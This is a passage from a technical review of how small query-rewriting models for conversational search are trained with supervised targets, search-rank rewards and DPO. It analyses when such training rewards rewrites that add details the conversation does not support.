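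Llama 2 13B, which is larger than most small rewriters, did best. On CAsT 2019, its nDCG@3 after reranking was about 0.59, which was 10.6% higher than the roughly 0.53 from ChatGPT's best prompt. On CAsT 2020 the advantage was 5.2%. Even Flan-T5 Large beat ChatGPT on nDCG@3 before reranking. Falcon and Mistral, each about nine times the size of Flan-T5 Large, did significantly worse than the comparison systems on CAsT 2019. The comparison was fair to ChatGPT, since the team tried 14 prompts, according to a short summary of the project by Rocchietti, Muntean and Nardini. But the ChatGPT model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now old, so the results are weak evidence about current chat models.

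This study includes no count of unsupported additions, but its printed examples contain several. In one conversation, the user asks for interesting facts about bees and then asks, "Why doesn't it spoil?" "It" refers to honey, which the assistant had mentioned, but the fine-tuned models received only the user's questions and had to guess. Three wrote "Why doesn't honey spoil?", while two others named the hive or beeswax. Mistral 7B inserted part of an answer, about a substance from bees that inhibits harmful microorganisms. The software was designed to cut off extra text after the first question mark, but this output had none. SFT had not fully stopped models from answering the question or generating extra text.

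In another conversation, the user asks which commercial plane is the biggest and then what "its" operational costs are. A faithful rewrite would ask about the operational costs of the biggest commercial plane. Instead, some models named the Boeing 747 and the rest named the Airbus A380, which is larger. Some also added fuel, labour and maintenance to the query. Rocchietti and colleagues suggest that a model's stored knowledge may be an advantage here, and it can help search when the guess is right. But the queries that named the 747 would search for the wrong plane, and the user would have no way of knowing why.

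### Training on GPT-4o's rewrites

Human rewrites are expensive, so developers often have a larger model write the target rewrites. Zheng and colleagues did this for SynRewrite, a version of Flan-T5 Large trained on TopiOCQA. For each training question, they gave GPT-4o the conversation, the passage known to be correct and the expected answer, and had it write a query. Flan-T5 then learned to produce that query from the conversation alone.

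After SFT came a preference step, which Zheng and colleagues describe as DPO. It uses pairs of rewrites for the same input x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, chosen with feedback from the system that searches and answers. In the variant they set out, the loss for a pair is

1 − σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) ÷ π₀(y⁺ | x)]) + σ(β log[π(y⁻ | x) ÷ π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this step, β sets how sharply the loss responds to changes, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred rewrite becomes more likely than it was at the start and the rejected one less likely. Neither term measures whether the conversation supports the preferred rewrite.

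The table gives results on the TopiOCQA test set. ROUGE-1 here measures how closely the final answer, written from the retrieved passages, matches the expected answer. ConvGQR is an earlier system that appends a guessed answer to its rewrite.

| Source of the query | Training targets | Search quality (MRR@5) | Answer overlap (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | None | 53.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, shown the answer | None | 73.1 | 34.3 |
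| Flan-T5 Large | None | 24.6 | 12.9 |
| Flan-T5 Large | Human rewrites | 45.7 | 23.9 |
| Flan-T5 Large | GPT-4o rewrites | 54.1 | 29.9 |
| SynRewrite (with the preference step) | GPT-4o rewrites | 56.3 | 29.6 |
| ConvGQR | Human rewrites | 55.3 | 25.4 |
| ConvGQR | GPT-4o rewrites | 68.4 | 30.9 |

Training the same small model on GPT-4o's rewrites instead of human ones raised MRR@5 by 8.4 points. SynRewrite also scored slightly higher than the human rewrites themselves. But GPT-4o was given the answer when writing its rewrites and the human annotators were not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote them.

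Because GPT-4o had access to the answer, it added unsupported details. In one test conversation, the user asks what "Neighborhood Watch" is, learns that it is an episode of the television series *White Collar*, and asks, "which episode is it?" GPT-4o's rewrite asks for its number in the third season, but nobody had mentioned a season. None of the small models trained on GPT-4o's rewrites added the season in this case. ConvGQR trained on human rewrites did worse, turning the title into "Montgomery Watch".

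Zheng and colleagues counted names leaked into rewrites from the correct passage or the answer. SynRewrite's rate was about 5%, half that of the GPT-4o rewrites it was trained on and slightly below that of human rewrites. They take this as evidence that the small model did not inherit the problem. But SynRewrite is never given the answer, so a name it invents counts as a leak only if it happens to be correct.

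When Zheng and colleagues tested the models trained on TopiOCQA on a different dataset, QReCC, the gain from GPT-4o's targets was also much smaller. For ConvGQR, it fell from 13.1 points of MRR@5 to 2.3. The model may have learned partly from details specific to the passages and answers in TopiOCQA.

### How a reference rewrite can reward invention

Suppose the reference rewrite in the *Arcadia* conversation ends with "first performed at the National Theatre in London". The model might give a probability of 0.9 to "performed", which it can copy from the query, and 0.02 to "at", which begins the unsupported phrase. Training then raises the score of "at" in proportion to 0.98 and the score of "performed" in proportion to 0.1, so the unsupported word has almost ten times as much influence as the copied one.

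Nothing in the input helps the model predict that a theatre comes next, so it can reduce its loss only by memorizing this example or by becoming more likely to add a venue whenever someone asks about a first performance. In the second case, it will also add venues for plays whose theatre it hasn't learned.

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) examined three chatbot datasets in which each reply was supposed to draw on a supplied text. Two linguists judged 200 human replies from each dataset and 200 replies from each of three models trained on that dataset. The table shows the share of replies with any content that the text did not support.

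| Source of the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2's hallucination rate was 15 to 19 points higher than that of its training data on every dataset. Dziri and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a model always continues from the reference text during training but from its own words in use, so an early error leads to more. CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with added signals that steer it towards supported content, hallucinated far less on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42% of its replies were faithful but unhelpful, mostly because they copied chunks of the source text without fitting them to the conversation.

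Rewriting datasets probably contain less unsupported content than this chat data, because at least half of the unsupported content in the human replies consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which people naturally share in chat but rarely put in search queries. The amplification is more worrying for rewriting, since a small share of bad targets could produce a larger share of bad rewrites.

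### What CANARD and QReCC contain

There seems to be no published audit that counts unsupported additions in CANARD or QReCC. Researchers have often assumed that human rewrites are correct. *Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering* (2020) states this assumption and uses it to attribute the remaining errors to the question-answering model.

Five reviewers went through QReCC and corrected the examples they agreed were wrong. Anantha and colleagues also had people grade 10,000 rewrites from a trained model to find the automatic score that best matched human judgement. The graders accepted a rewrite if it captured the context and made sense on its own, so a rewrite with an invented detail, such as an added theatre, could meet both conditions. The best match was a search measure, the overlap between the Google results for the model's rewrite and those for the human one.

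Another problem, for which the evidence is clearer, is that the reference can be faithful to the full conversation when the model sees only part of it. In a sample record that Elgohary and colleagues published from CANARD, the history begins with the name of a Wikipedia article, "Ara Parseghian". The user asks when Parseghian, a football coach, won his first title, and the answer is 1966. The next question is "what was their record for that year?", and the reference rewrite is "what was Ara Parseghian's record for 1966?" The full history contains both the name and the year. But if a developer trains the model on the user's questions alone, as Rocchietti and colleagues did with QReCC, the year is missing from the input and the model has to recall it or make it up.

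*CONQRR* (2021) reports that in some QReCC conversations taken from QuAC, the first question is ambiguous because it depends on topic information from the original dataset. The paper therefore replaces the first question of every conversation with the human rewrite, so that the history includes the topic's name. About 63,000 of QReCC's 80,000 questions come from QuAC-based conversations. Without this replacement, some of those conversations would train the model to name a person the user has not mentioned.

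This may partly explain why Rocchietti and colleagues' models so readily supplied details such as honey and the Boeing 747, since their training would often have rewarded such guesses. Adding the assistant's replies and the missing topics to the model's input would make many of these target rewrites faithful without changing their wording.

### Filtering the targets

Other bad targets need correcting. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this for general question answering, called Recall Rewrite. They argue that a model learns to invent facts when SFT requires it to state things it did not learn in pretraining, so Recall Rewrite removes those things from the training answers.

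The method first splits each answer into separate claims. For every claim that depends on factual knowledge, GPT-5 mini writes five questions, and the untrained base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen3 4B, about 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

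When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the original answers got 36.0% of its claims right, and the one trained on the filtered answers got 56.2%. But the second model refused 252 times, compared with 4 for the first, and made half as many correct claims. These figures measure factual accuracy, not faithfulness to a conversation.

In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only the share of the targets' factual claims that the model knew.

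| Known claims in the targets | Correct claims, 500 varied topics | Correct claims, 500 biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Removing all the unknown claims helped, but removing only enough to leave an even mix of known and unknown claims made almost no difference. The targets with no known claims were somewhat shorter, which may have affected the comparison. The result still suggests that a filter has to be thorough.

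Using this filter unchanged for query rewriting would be a mistake. A model that knows where *Arcadia* opened would pass the test for "at the National Theatre", so the detail would stay in the target and train the model to add details from memory. Such targets could also encourage the general reliance on memory that Goyal and colleagues found. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) points out this risk for systems that answer from retrieved documents.

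For a rewriter, the test should be whether the conversation supports the detail:

- Becker and colleagues keep a claim if the base model can recall it.
- A filter for rewrites would keep a detail if the history or the current query supports it.

The second rule applies regardless of what the model has learned or whether the detail is true. These cases show that the filter must also use exactly the history that the model will receive.

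| What the supplied history contains | Reference rewrite | Corrected target |
|---|---|---|
| *Arcadia* and Tom Stoppard | When was Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* first performed at the National Theatre? | When was Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* first performed? |
| *Arcadia*, but no author | When was Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* first performed? | When was the play *Arcadia* first performed? |
| *Arcadia*, wrongly credited to Harold Pinter | When was Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* first performed? | When was Harold Pinter's play *Arcadia* first performed? |
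| "A play set in an English country house" | When was *Arcadia* first performed? | When was the play set in an English country house first performed? |

The closest test of such a filter used ClimateGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers climate questions from retrieved passages. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) found that in one group of its training examples, the passages supported only 43% of the claims in the reference answers. When they left out that group and a smaller, well-supported one that came with it, together about 4% of the examples, the share of supported claims in the model's answers rose from 30% to 57%. When they also removed a set of tasks whose answers stayed close to the supplied text, the share fell to 49%, so good examples helped as well. Thulke and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the answers and did not systematically validate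 its scores with human raters, but a different automatic checker also found a large improvement.

Ren and colleagues filtered WeFair's actual rewriting targets in a similar way. Simple rules removed about half of the candidate rewrites, and language-model judges accepted about a third of the rest, leaving roughly one in six. If a rewrite kept the user's intent but added detail that the context did not support, the original query could still be kept, after a further check, as an example of when not to rewrite. The main experiments compare training stages and rewards, not filtered and unfiltered targets, so the filter's effect on hallucination is unknown. WeWrite's 2-billion-parameter version, retrained on the same data, still had a hallucination rate of 6.4%. If those data included the filtered targets, clean examples alone were not enough to prevent hallucination.

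Filters also make mistakes. Suppose 6% of 40,000 reference rewrites contain an unsupported addition, and a developer uses a checker that, like the commercial ones described earlier, catches 67% of the bad rewrites but wrongly rejects 11% of the good ones. It would remove about 1,600 of the 2,400 bad rewrites and 4,100 of the 37,600 good ones, reducing the share of bad rewrites from 6% to 2.3%. The good rewrites lost would probably include many with distant or indirect references, which are hard for the checker to judge and are the examples most useful for training a small model. Correcting a bad rewrite instead of deleting it keeps the example, but a wrong correction teaches the model to leave out something the search needs.

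A developer can also change the names in the history so that the model can't rely on memory. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) contains 99,094 question-answering examples in which the name that answers the question has been replaced with another of the same type, so that the passage contradicts what a model is likely to remember. For rewriting, the developer would make the same replacement in the history and the target. If Caryl Churchill becomes the author of *Arcadia* in both, a model that writes "Tom Stoppard" from memory gets a higher loss than one that copies the name from the conversation. The filtering has to come first, because an unsupported "at the National Theatre" would remain in the target after the replacement and the model would still learn to add it.

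## Training on search results, and why it can reward invention

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example rewrites. A developer who cares mainly about search can instead reward the model when its query brings the right passage near the top of the results. Queries from small rewriters trained this way retrieve passages much better than human rewrites do. But the reward depends only on where the passage ranks, so a guessed detail raises it as much as a supported one if both help the search equally. The published scores for these rewriters measure search quality but not how often the models invent content.

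### A reward for ranking the right passage

ConvSearch-R1, a system by Zhu and colleagues, trains small models in two stages. In the first, called warm-up, the model is given a prompt with worked examples and writes some reasoning and a rewrite for each training question. The researchers keep an output only if it has the right format and searching with its rewrite ranks the correct passage first, then fine-tune the model on the outputs they kept. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they kept outputs for 5,892 of 45,450 training questions in TopiOCQA and 7,759 of 29,596 in QReCC. The method needs no rewrites from people or larger models, but it does require a labelled correct passage for each question. The filter doesn't check rewrites against the conversation, so a rewrite that ranks the correct passage first through a lucky guess also becomes a training target.

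The second stage uses GRPO, which here samples eight rewrites of each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the correct passage has rank k in the search results, the reward is

R = 2 − (k − 1) ÷ 9, for ranks 1 to 10

R = (100 − k) ÷ 90, for ranks 11 to 100

R = 0, for anything lower

The reward therefore falls from 2 at rank 1 to 1 at rank 10 and 0 at rank 100. An output in the wrong format gets −0.1 instead. The format check is the only part of the reward that depends directly on the output's text.

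A search score such as MRR@3 would make a poor reward because it is zero whenever the relevant passage ranks below third. Most early attempts would score zero, and the model would get no reward for moving a passage from 90th place to 20th. Zhu and colleagues also tried two rewards that fall faster with rank, and the search scores were similar.

Suppose the model samples eight rewrites of the question about *Arcadia*. Six are the faithful "When was Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* first performed?", which ranks the right passage 40th and earns a reward of 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. The other two add a guessed answer, "The play premiered at the Royal Court Theatre in London in 1994." The theatre and the year are wrong, but words such as "premiered" and "London" match the passage and bring it to first place, which earns a reward of 2. The group's average reward is 1.0, so training makes the two rewrites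 with the guessed answer more likely and the six faithful ones less likely.

If the faithful rewrite had already ranked the passage first, padding it with guesses could not have raised the reward. The reward favours guessing only on questions where a faithful rewrite retrieves poorly. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so it may also start guessing where a faithful rewrite would have been enough.

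### What the trained model writes

The table shows MRR@3 with BM25 for Qwen2.5-3B at different stages of training.

| Source of the query | TopiOCQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Not available | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted only | 8.8 | 27.3 |
| Warm-up only | 14.8 | 47.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.6 | 51.7 |
| Both stages | 35.2 | 56.5 |

Most of the improvement on TopiOCQA came from reinforcement learning, but part of what the model learned was specific to one dataset. When Zhu and colleagues trained it on TopiOCQA and tested it on QReCC, it scored 46.2 instead of 56.5, though it still did better than the human rewrites.

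Human rewrites beat the trained model on one measure, recall in the first 100 results with BM25, where they scored 98.5% on QReCC and the model scored 88.1%. The model ranked the right passage at the top more often, but it also left it out of the first 100 more often. With a dense retriever, the model had the higher recall, 81.6% to 78.1%.

One example from Zhu and colleagues shows where some of the gain comes from. The conversation is about Wallis Simpson and her first husband, Earl Spencer. According to the conversation history, they met in 1916, lived in San Diego until 1921 and were living apart by September 1925. The user then asks whether they stayed together or eventually got divorced. Early in training, the model wrote "Did Wallis Simpson and Earl Spencer eventually get divorced?" This query is faithful, but the correct passage was not in the first 100 results, so it would receive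 no reward.

Late in training, the model answered the same prompt with a rewrite of about 270 words, and the passage came first in the search results. Some of the rewrite repeats the conversation, but the model also wrote that the couple married in 1928, moved to England in 1921 and divorced in 1928, and that Spencer died in England in 1954. None of this is in the conversation, and a wedding in 1928 contradicts it, because Spencer is already described there as her husband in 1925. The model had noted in its reasoning that there were "no direct statements about getting divorced", but it still included a divorce in the rewrite.

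Zhu and colleagues describe this text as a pseudo-passage that supplies missing information, and they give it as one reason for the model's success. They also credit the rewrite with covering both halves of the user's question. The example doesn't show how much of the effect came from the invented dates and how much from the names and places copied from the history. The paper doesn't report how many rewrites contain unsupported additions, so it is unclear how typical this one is.

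The longer output also takes time. Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, ran the released ConvSearch-R1 model and found that it generates about 400 tokens per question. At 8 milliseconds per token, the speed given earlier for a 2-billion-parameter model, that would take 3.2 seconds.

### Other rewards, and other shortcuts

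Rewarding a rewrite for leading to the right answer does not solve the problem. AdaQR, the method of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Query Rewriting*, doesn't need to know which passage is correct. It retrieves five passages with each candidate rewrite r and asks a language model how probable the known answer a is, given the history C, the original question q and one passage p at a time:

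reward = P(p₁ | r) × log p(a | C, q, p₁) + … + P(p₅ | r) × log p(a | C, q, p₅)

The weights P come from the retriever's scores and add up to 1. DPO then trains the rewriter to prefer candidates with higher rewards. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised MRR on QReCC from 45.9 to 52.3 with BM25. A version that used the rank of the correct passage reached 51.9.

The formula scores the answer using the original question, not the rewrite. An answer hidden in the rewrite therefore can't raise the score directly, but a false detail isn't penalized if the search still finds good passages. For example, a rewrite that names the Royal Court would earn a high reward if it retrieved a page giving 1993 as the year of the premiere.

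Models can also exploit a search reward without inventing anything. In *SAGE* (2025), which trained rewriters on single queries, the retrievers did so well with the original query that the model learned to copy it. The paper's remedy includes a fixed penalty for exact copies. In a conversational rewriter, the same penalty would discourage the model from leaving complete questions unchanged.

*ChatR1* (2025), which trains a model to search and answer in conversations, adds a reward based on human rewrites to keep the model's queries close to what the user wants. This could discourage padding, depending on how the reward treats extra words. But the method needs human rewrites, which TopiOCQA lacks, and if those rewrites contain unsupported additions, the model would be rewarded for making the same ones.

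### Longer queries without invented content

A rewriter can make a query more informative by taking more from the conversation. Ye, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Conversational Search*, prompted ChatGPT to write queries that keep the user's meaning, make sense on their own, include as much relevant information from the conversation as possible, and don't repeat an earlier question.

In one of their examples, the user has been asking about Robert Maynard Hutchins and wants to know what degree he "made known" for two-year studies. The right passage ranked 56th with a human rewrite that added only his name, and second with ChatGPT's rewrite, which also added "during his time as Chancellor of the University of Chicago". In another example, adding where and when the Wu-Tang Clan formed to a question about its founding members moved the right passage from 14th place to first. All of these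 details came from earlier turns, so the rewrites were faithful.

On QReCC with BM25, human rewrites reached an MRR of 39.8. ChatGPT's reached 47.0, and 49.4 after it edited them. The edited rewrites' lead of 9.6 points is more than half of ConvSearch-R1's lead over human rewrites on the same dataset. In the largest part of the dataset, the edited rewrites averaged 22 tokens, about twice as many as the human ones. If most of ChatGPT's additions came from the conversation, longer queries can provide much of their benefit without invention. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Ye and colleagues didn't count unsupported additions.

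Without worked examples in the prompt, ChatGPT's rewrites scored 42.6. Removing the instruction to be as informative as possible lowered the score to 41.5, while removing the instruction to keep the original meaning lowered it to 36.0.

Extra context can also hurt retrieval when the model misreads the question. In a conversation about the singer Cheryl, who had launched one charity in 2011 and announced a second in 2015, the user asked "For what charity?" The user meant the second, but ChatGPT wrote a detailed query about the first, and the right passage fell from first place to 25th. Every detail in the query appeared in the conversation history, so the error was choosing the wrong charity rather than adding unsupported information.

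### When a guess helps the search

BM25 adds up a score for each query word that a passage contains, and rare words count for more. A guess about the premiere of *Arcadia* adds words such as "premiered", "theatre" and "directed", which help to find the right passage even if the guess names the wrong theatre. But a wrong name such as "Royal Court" is also made up of rare words, so it raises the scores of passages about other plays at that theatre. If it raises them enough, they rank above the passage about *Arcadia*.

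*Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (2022) gives a reason why wrong details might not matter for dense retrievers. Its method, HyDE, has a language model write a pseudo-passage and then searches for real documents with similar vectors. The paper argues that although the pseudo-passage will probably contain errors, converting it to a vector loses much of the detail, so the vector mostly represents what the passage is about.

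*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) tested how much retrieval depends on the model's guess being right. The researchers asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 each test question and sorted the questions by whether it knew the answer. Then they added a pseudo-passage from the same model to each query. The table shows the change in nDCG@10, in points out of 100, with BM25 and with Contriever, a dense retriever.

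| Questions | Retriever | Model did not know the answer | Model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | BM25 | +7.4 | +9.4 |
| Natural Questions | Contriever | −2.3 | +2.5 |
| MS MARCO | BM25 | −1.1 | +4.0 |
| MS MARCO | Contriever | −14.1 | −8.2 |

When the model lacked the answer, pseudo-passages still helped BM25 considerably on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, but hurt it slightly on MS MARCO, a set of web searches. They hurt the dense retriever whenever the model lacked the answer, contrary to what HyDE's argument implies.

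On MS MARCO, when the model didn't know the answer, pseudo-passages still helped with "how" questions but not with "what" and "who" questions. Abe and colleagues attribute this to proper nouns. An answer to a "who" question usually contains a name, and a wrong name misdirects the search, while instructions seldom depend on a name. A model trained to rephrase the question instead of answering it was less sensitive to missing knowledge.

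Guesses also favour well-known subjects. When several things shared a name, pseudo-passages helped find documents about the most popular one, but were less helpful or even harmful for the others. If the rewriter guessed the answer, a user discussing James Shirley's seventeenth-century *Arcadia* could therefore get results about Tom Stoppard's play of the same name.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, suspect that pseudo-passages work mainly because the models have memorized the documents that the tests ask them to find. Using fact-checking claims, they checked whether each pseudo-passage contained a sentence that followed from the correct evidence. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia topics, BM25's first five results contained 31.0% of the evidence without a pseudo-passage and 36.4% with one from GPT-4o-mini. With a pseudo-passage, the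 figure was 40.5% when the passage contained such a sentence and 23.8% when it didn't.

The last figure doesn't prove that wrong guesses hurt, because the 31.0% is an average over all the claims, and the claims that GPT-4o-mini knew nothing about may have been harder to search for anyway. Abe and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each group of questions with its own score without pseudo-passages. Their results are better evidence, and they show that the effect of a wrong guess varies with the questions and the retriever.

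Neither study used conversations, and the models that wrote the pseudo-passages were not trained on search results. Reinforcement learning may teach a rewriter which kinds of guesses improve a particular retriever's results. That would make its inventions more useful for search without making them more accurate.

### Searching before guessing

A rewriter that can read search results has less need to guess. Coelho and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to rewrite a question, read the first five passages that the search returns, and rewrite again, up to five times. At each step, the model can resolve references in the question, rephrase the query, write a pseudo-passage or stop. They first trained it to imitate examples from a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, then used GRPO with the same reward formula as ConvSearch-R1, applied only to the final query.

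With BM25, the new system reached an MRR of 41.4 on TopiOCQA. The best ConvSearch-R1 model scored 37.8, and a version of the new system limited to one free-form rewrite scored 34.3. On QReCC, the new system scored 57.2, slightly above ConvSearch-R1's 56.5.

After reinforcement learning, the model always resolved the references first and usually ended with a pseudo-passage. Coelho and colleagues ran three tests to check whether the model based these pseudo-passages on what it had read.

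- A model allowed to write only one pseudo-passage, without searching first, reached an nDCG@3 of 30.3 on TopiOCQA, against 40.6 for the full system.
- When they replaced the retrieved passages with ones from an unrelated question, the full system's score fell from 40.6 to 25.3.
- They divided the number of different words that a pseudo-passage shared with the retrieved passages by the number of different words in both together. The average was 0.137, against 0.014 for passages from an unrelated question. The model seldom copied whole phrases.

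These results show that the model uses the text it is given, but not that its statements are correct. A pseudo-passage about *Arcadia* would share many words with real passages about the play even if it named the wrong theatre. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Coelho and colleagues report a count of unsupported additions.

The paper says the search reward alone taught the model to use the retrieved text. But the prompt also told the model to adopt names, dates and technical terms from the passages, so that instruction may explain part of the change. The same prompt told the model to write pseudo-passages from its own knowledge, which makes the change more striking.

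A detail from a retrieved page is still an unsupported addition if nobody mentioned it in the conversation. Unlike a date from the model's memory, it has a source that someone can check, but that source can be the wrong one. If the first search for *Arcadia* returns a page about Shirley's play, the next query may include that play's date and lead the search further from Stoppard's.

### Does it matter if the query is false?

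One position is that a query is only a tool for finding passages. If the software discards the query after the search and the answer comes from the retrieved documents, a false date in the query never reaches the user. HyDE rests on this view, and ConvSearch-R1's search scores support it. Requiring faithful queries might mean finding fewer of the right passages, which would make the user's answer worse.

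The other position is that rewrites are often used for more than search. An assistant may show the query to the user, pass it to the answering model in place of the original message, or act on it. If an answering model received the long query about Wallis Simpson, its input would include a 1928 wedding that came from neither the user nor a document. A shopping agent that received "dairy-free crepe cake" could order the wrong cake. In these systems the rewrite has to be faithful, no matter how good its search results are.

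Even when the software discards the query after the search, a false detail in it can reach the user. If a wrong year leads the search to a page with the same mistake, the answering model may repeat that year and cite the page. Rank rewards can discourage such guesses during training, when the correct passage is known, but not once the model is in use.

The argument that invention is harmless is also weaker outside the usual test collections. TopiOCQA uses Wikipedia, and language models were trained on most of it, so many of their guesses will be close to the truth. A model that rewrites queries for a company's internal documents was not trained on those documents, so its guesses about names and dates will mostly be wrong.

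A system can avoid the conflict by using a plain rewrite for display, answering and actions, and sending a longer one to the search engine. Coelho and colleagues' model already writes something close to the plain rewrite in its first step. But the reward depends only on the final query, so training does not directly check whether that first version is faithful.

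## Training against unfaithful rewrites with preferences and exact-match rewards

Rewards based on search results don't depend on how a rewrite is worded, so they can't discourage an invented detail that helps the search. Two other methods train on the wording itself. DPO can train a model to favour a faithful rewrite over an unfaithful one. WeFair, the WeChat rewriter that hallucinated least among the small models compared earlier, is rewarded in its last stage of training for reproducing exactly what the user typed next. Most of the preference experiments described here measured faithfulness or general quality in tasks other than query rewriting. The WeFair experiments measured whether rewrites were right overall, and didn't count invented content at each stage of training.

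### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the standard form of the loss. For an input x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, it is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) ÷ π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) ÷ π₀(y⁻ | x)])

As in SynRewrite's variant of this loss, π is the model being trained and π₀ is the model before this stage, usually the result of SFT. For a rewriter, x is the history and the current query. Each logarithm is positive if that rewrite is more likely under π than under π₀.

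Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred rewrite and quarters that of the rejected one. The loss then falls to 0.59 if β is 0.1, and to 0.30 if β is 0.5. A pair affects training less as its loss falls, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

### A useful pair

For the *Arcadia* conversation, a useful pair would be:

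- Preferred: "When was Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* first performed?"
- Rejected: "When was Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* first performed at the National Theatre in London?"

The two rewrites are identical up to "performed". Each word's probability depends only on the input and the words before it, so the shared words have the same probability in both rewrites and cancel out of the loss. The pair therefore trains the model on a single decision, whether to end the question after "performed" or go on to name a theatre.

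Suppose the preferred rewrite were "When did *Arcadia* premiere?" instead. It is also faithful, but the two rewrites are now 12 word changes apart rather than six. The model could learn to leave out the theatre, but it could also learn to leave out the playwright or to write shorter queries.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score for how much of the difference within a pair is the difference a developer wants:

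score = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) ÷ (edit distance + gap in log probability + 1)

The reward gap comes from a separate model that rates both outputs. Huang and Goyal trained three chat models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on different sets of pairs. A set's average score correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in the model's win rate against GPT-4. Training Llama 3.2 1B on pairs of its own outputs raised its win rate from 14.2% to 22.8%. Training it on pairs in which a stronger model's output was always preferred to a weaker model's lowered it from 14.2% to 10.3%, and models trained this way picked up stylistic habits such as using emojis. A developer who always prefers GPT-4o's rewrites to a small model's could likewise end up teaching GPT-4o's style instead of faithfulness.

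Pairs can also be too similar. The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two outputs, so it can fall while both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. With a rewriter, the lost probability might go to another faithful wording, which would be harmless, or to a query that names the Royal Court.

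This doesn't rule out the *Arcadia* pair, because similarity between the model's internal states predicted the problem, while similarity in wording predicted it poorly. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, removing the pairs with the most similar internal states prevented the damage better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

The effect of DPO also depends on how the preferred rewrite is chosen. Zahraei and colleagues found that Tulu 3 8B became less faithful after DPO, so the method doesn't by itself favour faithfulness. *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search* (2026) reports a Kendall correlation of only 0.36 on TopiOCQA between rankings of rewrites by rewriting preference and by retrieval preference. If there were no ties, the two rankings would order about a third of pairs differently. The proposed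 remedy is to train on both kinds of preference, plus one for the final response, with a tag in the prompt to specify which the model should follow.

### Generating the rejected examples

Writing thousands of unfaithful rewrites by hand would be expensive. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to generate unfaithful text automatically. *RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to clarifying questions, which a search system asks when a query is ambiguous. In *RAC*, a question is faithful if the retrieved passages support it.

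Kebir and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The grounded copy learned to write a clarifying question from the user's query and the passages. The ungrounded copy received only the query. To make a rejected example, the software picks one of them at random for each token:

next token = a sample from the ungrounded model, with probability α

next token = a sample from the grounded model, with probability 1 − α

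Both models continue from the same words, so the result is usually fluent but contains details with no source in the passages. The preferred example is the question from the original dataset. The final training loss weights DPO and SFT equally.

The noise weight α needs to be in a middle range. In Duong and colleagues' experiments with summaries and descriptions of tables, a low α made the rejected text so similar to the model's normal output that training lowered the probability of both good and bad text, and the model began to repeat itself. With a high α, the rejected text was so easy to recognize that the model learned little. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. Kebir and colleagues used 0.7 for their main results. In an example about a skin condition, the mixture at 0.8 produced text that was no longer a question but a set of instructions involving an old razor blade.

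The table compares RAC after SFT alone with the version that adds DPO. AlignScore automatically measures how well the passages support the question. GPT-4 also compared the two versions for faithfulness, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Dataset | AlignScore, SFT | AlignScore, with DPO | GPT-4 preferred SFT | GPT-4 preferred DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qulac | 79.1 | 81.7 | 20.6% | 28.9% |
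| ClariQ | 51.3 | 52.4 | 22.9% | 28.4% |
| PaQa | 43.4 | 45.8 | 33.4% | 36.2% |
| CAmbigNQ | 47.6 | 50.0 | 11.5% | 16.3% |

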